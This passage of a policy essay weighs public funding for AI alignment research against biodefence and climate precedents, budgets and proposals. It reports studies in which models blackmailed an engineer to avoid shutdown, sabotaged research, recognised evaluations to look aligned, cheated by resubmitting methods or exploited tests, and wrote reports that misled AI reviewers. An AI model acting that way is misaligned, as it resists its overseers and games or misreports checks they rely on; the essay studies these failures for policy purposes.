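At $313 per DALY, 5.5 million DALYs would justify about $1.7 billion a year, close to what the American programme was spending by 2000. But most of the deaths were in poor countries, so a funder who counted only American deaths, as NIH does in its burden figures, would have provided very little even in 2000. In 1990, funders had no count to use.

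### A price for damage that comes later

Economists found a way to include future climate damage in today's decisions. The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the harm that one more ton of carbon dioxide will do:

social cost of carbon = sum over future years of (extra damage in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t)

As with lives saved in the distant future, a higher discount rate r makes later damage count for less. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2% makes a loss in 100 years count about 2.7 times as much.

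American agencies began using such prices more widely after a 2007 court ruling. The government had set fuel-economy rules without putting any value on lower emissions, because estimates varied so much. The judges replied that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero".

The official price has changed a great deal since then.

| Date | Price of a ton of carbon dioxide | Main assumptions |
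|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | Damage worldwide, discounted at 3% |
| 2017–2020 | $1 to $7 | Damage in the United States only, discounted at 7% or 3% |
| 2021 | $51 | Damage worldwide, discounted at 3% |
| 2023 | $190 | Damage worldwide, discounted at 2%, with newer estimates of damage |
| From 2025 | None in most decisions | Agencies leave it out unless a law requires it |

Newer science explains part of the rise to $190, but the fall after 2016 came from decisions to ignore damage abroad and allow a higher discount rate. These choices would affect a research budget based on returns. The United States emits about 5 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. Research that reduced this by 1% would be worth $9.5 billion a year at $190 a ton, but $50 million at $1.

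In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that set the price, and in May the White House budget office told agencies to stop using it wherever the law allowed. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The research programme lost support too. The administration dismissed the people writing the next national assessment in 2025, and in January 2026 it announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

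### Which of the two does AI resemble?

In some ways AI is where climate change was in 1990. Researchers can measure how capable AI systems are becoming, an international panel of experts publishes regular safety reports, and the death toll is small. But nobody has a formula like Arrhenius's for calculating how much harm greater capability would cause, or a range of estimates as narrow as Charney's.

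What funders know about AI is closer to what officials knew about bioterrorism. Experts can describe several possible disasters and judge how bad each would be, but they disagree widely about how likely each is. A capable AI system that recognizes safety tests might adapt to them, as a terrorist adapts to defences. Research can also add to the danger in both fields. Some alignment work, for example, makes AI systems more capable.

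Biodefence is also a better guide to how quickly funding can grow after a shock. NIAID's biodefence budget grew 38-fold in three years, and the CDC's list was already available to guide the spending. If an AI disaster had the same effect, much of the new money would probably go to whatever research priorities were already listed. Agreeing on a good list would therefore be worthwhile even for a government that isn't yet willing to fund much of it.

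Neither biodefence nor climate change is a good comparison for the worst AI outcomes, which might leave no chance to try again. The anthrax letters left the government fully able to respond, and scientists already knew how to make vaccines and antibiotics. Warming builds up over decades, which gives governments time to correct some of their mistakes.

Most of the money in the American climate programme went to finding out how serious the problem was, and governments already knew that burning less fossil fuel would reduce it. Alignment researchers are still looking for a remedy, so their work is more likely to fail but could be worth more if it succeeds. AI might be easier to regulate, because a few companies build the most capable systems, while almost everyone burns fossil fuels.

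Public support for both older programmes also proved fragile. NIAID began to retreat from biodefence in 2026, and the government dropped its official price on climate damage even though the evidence for that damage was much stronger than in 1990. If an alignment programme depended on an official estimate of the risk from AI, a new administration could remove the case for its budget by withdrawing the estimate, even if it had learned nothing new about AI.

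## Would more public money produce useful alignment research?

A funder that ranks research by expected returns needs to know whether alignment research is making progress, how much more money the field could use, and whether companies would do the work without public funding. It also has to allow for the chance that the research makes dangerous systems arrive sooner.

### Progress on today's models

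In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learned from a company's emails that an engineer was going to shut it down and that the engineer was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour. The company first trained its model Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also gave ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this data.

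Training on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice worked as well as training on near-copies of the test, with a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on near-copies had not improved results on audits it wasn't trained for. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies risky because a problem can remain after the test stops detecting it.

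A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had trained on near-copies of the dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than its successors. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations because it had detected that they were tests, which is another reason to distrust its good scores.

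Researchers disagree about how far such training carries over. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in similar experiments the benefits of the documents lasted through later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values depending on which documents they were trained on first. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after models were trained to reason. In realistic tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

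The two companies used different models and documents. The later training in Anthropic's experiment was also itself meant to make the model harmless, which may have preserved the effect. Paying an independent group to test which of these differences matters would be a sensible use of a grant.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging about the overall record. Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so researchers are gradually losing one of their main ways of catching misbehaviour.

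So money can buy progress on faults that researchers already know how to measure, but it is much less clear that this progress will matter for systems more capable than people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Growiec and Prettner go further, arguing that training on human feedback will not work for superhuman systems and that developers will have to get alignment right on the first critical try.

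### How much money could the field use?

About 620 people at roughly 70 organizations worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, about twice as many people as estimated for 2022. The field is larger than this count, which misses many university researchers and Chinese groups, but it is still a small part of AI research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory has estimated that about 2% of AI articles are about safety.

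If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including computing, the 620 people in the count would cost $186 million a year. The field has been growing by about 21% a year, which would add about 130 people at a cost of $39 million a year. A programme that spent $100 million a year on new specialists would need about 330 of them, and finding them would take more than two years at that rate. At the flat NIH rate, the superforecasters' estimate would justify spending $210 million a year, which would pay for 700 researchers, more than everyone in the count.

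Money attracts people from other disciplines, as the Alignment Project's 800 applications show, so a funder doesn't have to wait for the field to grow by itself. But newcomers need experienced people to work with, and there would be few for each newcomer if many arrived at once. An extra few tens of millions of dollars a year looks easy to use well, but several hundred million probably wouldn't be, at least if most of it went on salaries.

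Some useful experiments need little computing power, but access to models is harder to buy. Kutasov and colleagues retrained versions of Claude from before its alignment training was complete, which outsiders normally can't pay to do. Researchers elsewhere can run similar experiments on models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. For the most capable systems, though, a government may need to negotiate access as well as award grants.

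### Would companies pay for it anyway?

Anthropic and OpenAI funded and published much of the research above. They have good commercial reasons to do such work, since few businesses would give an AI access to their email if it might blackmail the staff. Companies sometimes seek this expertise from outside too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, a start-up that studies how AI models work internally.

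A grant achieves very little if it funds a project that a company was about to do anyway. If the company would have done the project a year later, the grant gets it done a year sooner. Public money is therefore most useful for the exploratory work in which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that companies will underinvest.

Two leading interpretability teams have recently moved away from long-term work. Lindsey says Anthropic's team used to pursue a full understanding of how models work, and now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

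That might leave a gap for public funders, or the teams might have dropped the long-term work because it wasn't going well. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire's Cammarata thinks the field gave up too easily. Researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model, and concluded that networks tangle unrelated ideas together. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in that model's design. With ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and a public funder could have other groups check it fairly cheaply.

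Companies' spending on alignment is hard to determine. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts Google DeepMind's total spending in 2024 at £1.3 billion, excluding most of its computing, but gives no figure for safety. The 2025 count of researchers lists 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and those numbers are probably too low. At $1 million a year each, these 85 researchers would cost $85 million a year. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, announced a $40 million call for technical safety proposals in early 2025. The Alignment Project's whole fund was about $35 million, so even a modest public programme could noticeably increase total spending.

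Company commitments can also be short-lived. As Gan recalls, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Governments can break their promises too, as the coronavirus grants showed, but a multi-year grant already awarded gives researchers some protection when a company's priorities change.

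### Could alignment research make AI more dangerous?

Some critics worry that alignment research will speed up the development of the systems it is supposed to make safe. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into products that attracted enormous investment. If a grant leads to another discovery like that, dangerous systems could arrive sooner, leaving researchers less time to prepare.

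The usual reply is that companies already spend so much on making AI more capable that a little accidental help hardly matters. Gan's model can be used to put a rough number on this. In its starting scenario, a company uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 5% to make it safer, and reaches the most advanced system after 18 months. The pace of progress depends on the square root of the computing power devoted to it. Suppose a tenth of the safety work helped capabilities as much as ordinary capability research does. The pace would then rise by

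√(50.5 ÷ 50) − 1 ≈ 0.5%

The most advanced system would arrive about two days early. Even if all the safety work helped capabilities this much, the system would arrive only about 16 days early.

The reply is right about typical projects but not about rare discoveries, which can be worth far more than the computing power spent on them. Nobody knew beforehand how much human feedback would change the industry. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed rule for safety spending before knowing how well safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. A funder can reduce that risk by preferring tests, monitoring and ways to verify a model's behaviour over methods that make models better at following instructions, although a good test can also show developers what to improve. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose projects carefully but a weak reason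 to refuse to fund the field.

### When AI does the research

AI agents can now do some alignment research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the results, partly on a test the agents never saw.

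The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each researcher up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130 over that time, plus chips. The human researchers received $150 an hour.

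The comparison was unfair to the humans, who couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

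This weakens the case for grants to fix faults that already have a good test, but it makes other work, such as building new tests, more valuable. Suppose a team needs one person-year to build a reliable test for a new fault and four more to find a fix. At $300,000 a year, each fault costs $1.5 million. If agents can find the fix for a few thousand dollars, the same money pays for almost five tests and their fixes. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

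Agents are much harder to use where nobody has a reliable test. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method, which could raise their score by chance. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes worse problems in less controlled work. AI systems sometimes write reports that falsely convince an AI reviewer they have accomplished something, even when the reviewer has instructions to look for that kind of cheating. If an agent claimed to have made a superhuman system safe, someone would still have to judge whether its argument was right.

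A funder could reasonably wait for better and cheaper agents before paying for routine fixes. There is less reason to delay training people who can check the agents' work, because that takes years. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because some serious faults may appear only when a model works for days at a time, and each experiment on those faults would also take days.

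### What a billion dollars might buy

Published estimates of how much safety spending lowers the risk are based on judgement. The table converts three models to the same unit and shows two versions of Jones's. The last column assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone, but counts only 340 million American lives, at $10 million each.

| Model | Percentage points of risk removed per $1 billion | Assumption that matters most | Benefit per dollar |
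|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline curve | 0.000012 | A year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk | $0.41 |
| Shulman and Thornley | 0.00025 | A $400 billion package prevents a catastrophe in one world in 1,000 | $8.50 |
| Jones, constant effectiveness of 0.01 | 0.0035 | Doubling even a small field's budget lowers the risk by 0.7% | $120 |
| Gan, lower-risk scenario | 1 | Safety research responds strongly to extra computing power | $36,000 |

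The third row assumes a 1% risk and a field that spends $200 million a year, so doubling its budget for a decade costs $2 billion. The last row assumes that customers pay an AI company $5 billion a month for the services they would lose. Shulman and Thornley's figure is an average for a package of mostly pandemic measures.

The highest estimate is almost 90,000 times the lowest. Even the two versions of Jones's model differ by a factor of about 300 on what the first few billion dollars achieve, and a $100 million programme falls within that spending range.

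Hubinger's essay uses a chart by Anthropic's Chris Olah that shows a range of views on how hard alignment will be. Public money matters most if the difficulty falls in the middle of that range, because the companies' own work will probably be enough if alignment is easy, and no affordable programme will solve it if it is close to impossible.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is in this middle range, and that AI would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone. If another $1 billion of research lowered the 10% chance to 9.9%, it would reduce the overall risk by 0.02 percentage points and return about $680 per dollar spent. To break even, the research would need to cut that 10% chance by only about one part in 68,000.

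More public money might not produce useful alignment research if it funds more of the same work. *Returning to ARC*, an essay about the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of alignment, argues that many current methods for preventing malicious behaviour will stop working at about the same point, when people can no longer recognize that behaviour even if someone points it out. If so, another project that depends on human judgement would add little to the existing ones. A project that doesn't depend on it could be a better use of public money even if it is much less likely to succeed.

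## Proposals for public alignment funding and the rules they imply

Governments were already paying for some alignment research in 2026, but their budgets often group it with testing and standards. An agency can spend $50 million testing which AI models are dangerous without funding any research on how to make them safe.

### What governments spend now

Britain has the most money that is clearly for research. The Alignment Project has £27 million, part of which is private, and Safeguarded AI, a programme that uses mathematical proofs to keep AI systems within agreed limits, has £59 million. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs risky projects, sponsors Safeguarded AI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Two smaller British schemes are only loosely connected to alignment. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund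 launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports grants for studying what happens when systems such as hospitals and power grids come to depend on AI.

In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the money's purposes as testing, research and technical standards. If a quarter went to outside alignment grants, that would be £30 million, slightly more than the first round of the Alignment Project. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom do alignment research, so any division between research and testing is rough.

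American spending is harder to add up because it is part of wider programmes. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* reports that Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal year 2026. Congress also allowed up to $10 million for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The NSF has archived its $10.9 million programme on safe learning systems. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, pays for work on whether AI systems can be fooled and how reliably they perform, which only partly overlaps with alignment.

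Elsewhere the sums are small or unclear. In 2024 Canada promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, to cover both research and testing. The European Union funds research on trustworthy AI through its general research programme, Horizon Europe. In 2025 it also offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing dangerous models, but this is regulatory work. Singapore put S$50 million into a centre that later became its AI safety institute. India's national AI programme, approved in 2024, assigned about 0.2% of its budget to safe and trusted AI. Japan and South Korea have institutes that mostly test models and write guidance. China supports alignment research at universities and state-backed laboratories, but nobody has published a reliable total.

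Leaving China out, public grants aimed squarely at alignment probably come to some tens of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

### A third of AI research budgets

The best-known proposal would greatly raise that amount. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. If safety's share of funding is the same as its share of publications, it would have to rise at least elevenfold to reach one third.

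This is a portfolio rule because it reserves a share of funding without estimating the danger or the return. Bengio and colleagues justify the fraction by saying it would make funding for safety comparable to that for AI capabilities. But the other two thirds could all go to capabilities, which would then get twice as much as safety. They give no reason for choosing a third over a fifth or a half.

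A fixed share is sensible in that funding for safety research doubles, without a new vote, if a government doubles its spending on making AI more powerful. But safety funding also falls when the government cuts AI research, even though companies may be advancing just as quickly as before.

The size of the safety budget depends heavily on what counts as AI research. American civilian agencies spent roughly $2 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s, and a third of that is about $670 million. In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research across 278 projects (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Counting those projects as AI research would add about $1.7 billion to the safety budget over the life of the mission, which is a bigger difference than setting the share at a quarter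 instead of a third would make.

The other rules judge the $670 million very differently:

- On realized burden it is absurd. A count of 100 AI deaths a year justified only $1.6 million for research on all AI harm.
- On expected burden, at the flat NIH rate, it fits someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1.2%. That lies between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3%.
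- Merit reviewers would probably run out of good proposals. At the average size of an Alignment Project grant, about $600,000, the money would pay for 1,100 projects a year, more than the 800 or so applications the fund received.
- On expected returns, using Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices, ten years of such spending breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk of global catastrophe by about 1 in 96,000. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate would need the research to remove about 2% of the risk.

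The one-third rule covers much more than alignment, which weakens the objection about proposals. Bengio and colleagues include bias, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. If alignment got a quarter of the money, it would receive about $170 million a year, enough to employ 560 researchers. Hiring them would nearly double the 620 people in the 2025 count, which is ambitious but possible over several years.

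### What Washington has asked for

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed several kinds of alignment research without calling them that. It recommended that DARPA lead a programme with NIST's centre and the NSF on interpretability, on controlling AI systems and on making them harder to fool. It also recommended prioritising these subjects in the national plan for AI research and holding a hackathon in which academics would look for flaws in AI systems. The Action Plan set no budget for any of this.

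The proposal justified funding mainly by its expected return, which was usable AI. Developers can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, so relying on one is risky in defence or wherever lives are at stake. A funder can accept this argument even if they think the chance of extinction is zero. But the argument favours research that makes the next few generations of models dependable enough to deploy, and gives much less support to work that would matter only for systems more capable than people.

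Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, proposed a specific amount. His bill would write NIST's centre into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would have to provide the money in a separate bill. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

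Obernolte started from the centre's duties and asked what they would cost. That isn't one of the four rules, but the answer can still be checked against them. At the flat NIH rate, $20 million a year corresponds to a 0.04% chance of extinction by 2100 and $100 million to about 0.18%, so even the larger sum is modest by the superforecasters' estimate. Most of the money would buy testing, though, and while expected burden can show that the problem justifies $100 million, it can't show that another evaluator would do more good than another alignment researcher.

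By September, Congress had dozens of bills before it to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). That month, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

Some proposals are much larger, such as the economist Samuel Hammond's 2023 call for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", in which the government would make the leading companies work together on alignment and test risky models in secure facilities. The Genesis Mission shows that the federal government can assemble billions of dollars for a research mission when it wants to. One per cent of that commitment would be $50 million, several times what the NSF spent on safe learning systems.

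A mission relies on the returns method, and works best when its managers know roughly what they are trying to build. The physicists of the original Manhattan Project had a theory of the bomb, but alignment researchers don't agree on which methods will still work on superhuman systems. A portfolio funder would therefore worry about a single director putting most of the money on one method. ARIA made that kind of bet on mathematical proofs, but with a budget it could afford to lose. A billion-dollar mission should probably start as several competing missions.

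### Sharing the bill between countries

Suppose a $1 billion research programme would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. It would save 69 expected lives in Britain, worth $690 million at $10 million each, so Britain would not pay for it alone. The same programme would be worth $3.4 billion to the United States. If Britain contributed $35 million to a joint programme, it would receive benefits worth about 20 times its contribution. It would gain even more by letting other countries pay the full cost, which is why shared projects need an agreement.

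The most expensive proposal is a shared laboratory, or "CERN for AI". The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed one in 2025 and estimated that it would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. To justify that by expected deaths alone, again at the NIH rate, a European funder would need to believe that the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 14%. The think tank's case also rested on building advanced AI and helping European industry compete. A laboratory for alignment only would cost far less, but it would still need access to models like those the companies are building.

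Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles for the compact. The first is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The other three cover openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and beneficial use. Britain has also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise.

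The announcement includes no pledge of research money, although the first principle is close to a definition of solved alignment. On the same day, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Governments that signed the compact would be promising something nobody yet knows how to deliver. A joint research fund would be an obvious addition, and easier to agree on than limits on development, because no country would have to fall behind. Limits would need the support of both leading AI powers, the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain's plan needs it too.

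### Levies, prizes and promises to buy

A levy, such as the tax on AI chips that Jones suggests, would make AI developers pay for the research. British gambling operators have paid a similar compulsory levy since April 2025, and a fifth of the proceeds goes to research on gambling harm. The gambling levy replaced voluntary donations, which critics had said gave the industry too much influence over the research.

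The argument for a levy is that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it, but this principle doesn't set the rate. If AI developers together earn $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, and one of 0.21% would raise the $210 million that the superforecasters' estimate would justify at the flat rate. A levy would also free the field from bargaining with Congress every year, which would help researchers plan their careers. The companies might respond by cutting their own safety work. If the government let them deduct the cost of that work from the levy to prevent this, the companies would again decide what the research is about.

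Bengio and colleagues also suggest prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2009 donors promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, so that manufacturers could count on sales in poor countries. Governments buy a lot of AI and could promise to pay extra for systems that pass a demanding independent check.

Both tools follow the returns method, except that the funder pays after the result and doesn't have to forecast it. Suppose a government offers $50 million for a tool that finds 95% of the faults planted in models the tool's inventors have never seen. If there is a one-in-five chance that anyone wins, the expected cost is $10 million. Reviewers don't need to pick the most promising team in advance, which is useful because they agree so little with each other.

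DARPA ran a contest like this from 2023 to 2025, paying millions of dollars to teams whose AI systems could find and repair flaws in software. The organizers had planted flaws in the software, so they knew many of the answers. Alignment researchers can plant faults in models too, but a tool that catches those may miss faults that arise by accident in training. A contestant could also win by exploiting the test, as Codex did with its table of outputs. If the judges can recognize a better test, a prize for one makes more sense, since AI agents can already fix well-defined faults cheaply.

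| Proposal | Sum | Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 | Rule it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third for safety (Bengio and colleagues) | About $670 million a year for US civilian agencies | Reserved share of AI research budgets | Recommendation | Portfolio |
| AI Action Plan (White House) | None set | DARPA-led programme and a hackathon | Federal policy since July 2025 | Returns, mainly from more dependable AI |
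| NIST's AI centre (Obernolte) | $20 million a year; amendment for $100 million withdrawn | Permanent centre, mostly for testing | Approved by a House committee | Cost of the centre's duties |
| AI Security Institute (UK Treasury) | £120 million | Testing, research and standards | Announced for the October Budget | Portfolio of AI-related risks |
| "Manhattan Project for AI safety" (Hammond) | None set | Government-led mission with the companies | Proposal | Returns |
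| "CERN for AI" (Centre for Future Generations) | €30–35 billion over three years | Shared laboratory | Proposal | Returns, including economic growth |
| Manchester Compact (UK government) | None for research | International principles | Planned for the 2027 G20 | None |
| Levy on developers or chips (Jones and others) | $100 million a year at 0.1% of $100 billion | Compulsory payments | Proposal | Polluter pays; another rule must set the rate |
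| Prizes and purchase commitments (Bengio and colleagues) | None set | Payment on success | Recommendation | Returns |

### Objections to spending the money

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told lawmakers in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The House bill would give the NSF $7.0 billion, about 20% less than it has now, and the president had asked for a cut of nearly 55% (COSSA, 2026, *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis*). Senators have instead proposed a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Congress faces a deadline of 11 December.

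If the House figure became law and the NSF had to find $100 million for alignment, every other field would lose another 1.4% on average. A chemist who has just lost a grant can reasonably ask why a hazard that has caused almost no deaths should come first. Under the returns method, it should come first only if the next alignment grant is likely to achieve more than the chemist's, and nobody has measured that. This is a good argument for starting with tens of millions of dollars. It is also an argument against some of the proposed savings, such as the president's proposal to close the NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, which supports the kinds of researchers that the Alignment Project has been trying to recruit.

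Other critics would spend the money on harm that AI is doing now. The British Budget mostly matched their priorities. It set aside £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence schemes, compared with £120 million for the AI Security Institute. It also provided £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. A month later, someone attacked the work and pensions ministry's computers, apparently with the help of AI tools.

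Bengio and colleagues reply that present and future risks often have the same causes and remedies, so governments needn't choose between them. That is true of a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user because it has learned to please people, but not of unemployment, which a perfectly obedient AI could cause. The burden method doesn't help the critics much either, because job losses and fraud add little to a count of deaths and illness. The critics would need to measure harm in money or wages, and by that measure present harms could easily outrank anything alignment researchers have observed so far.

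The most serious objection to public funding is that AI companies will capture the benefits. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it argued that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". If so, the companies selling AI stand to gain a great deal and ought to pay for the research.

AI companies do pay for some of this research, which creates a different problem. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support the fund. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported the donations "amid questions over digital sovereignty". OpenAI's Mia Glaese defended them to the UK government, saying the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions. Reviewers chose the winning projects, which limits a donor's influence over any single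 grant. But a donor can decline to fund another round, and researchers who need its models have a reason not to annoy it.

A levy would remove the first of those pressures. Public funders could address the second by buying their own computing power. The House committee that approved Obernolte's bill also voted 29–0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This pilot scheme gives academics access to computers and data. Obernolte, who sponsored that bill too, worried that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only in private at large companies. The scheme would help alignment researchers most if it also gave them access to the internals of the companies' strongest models, which a government can't buy with a computing budget.
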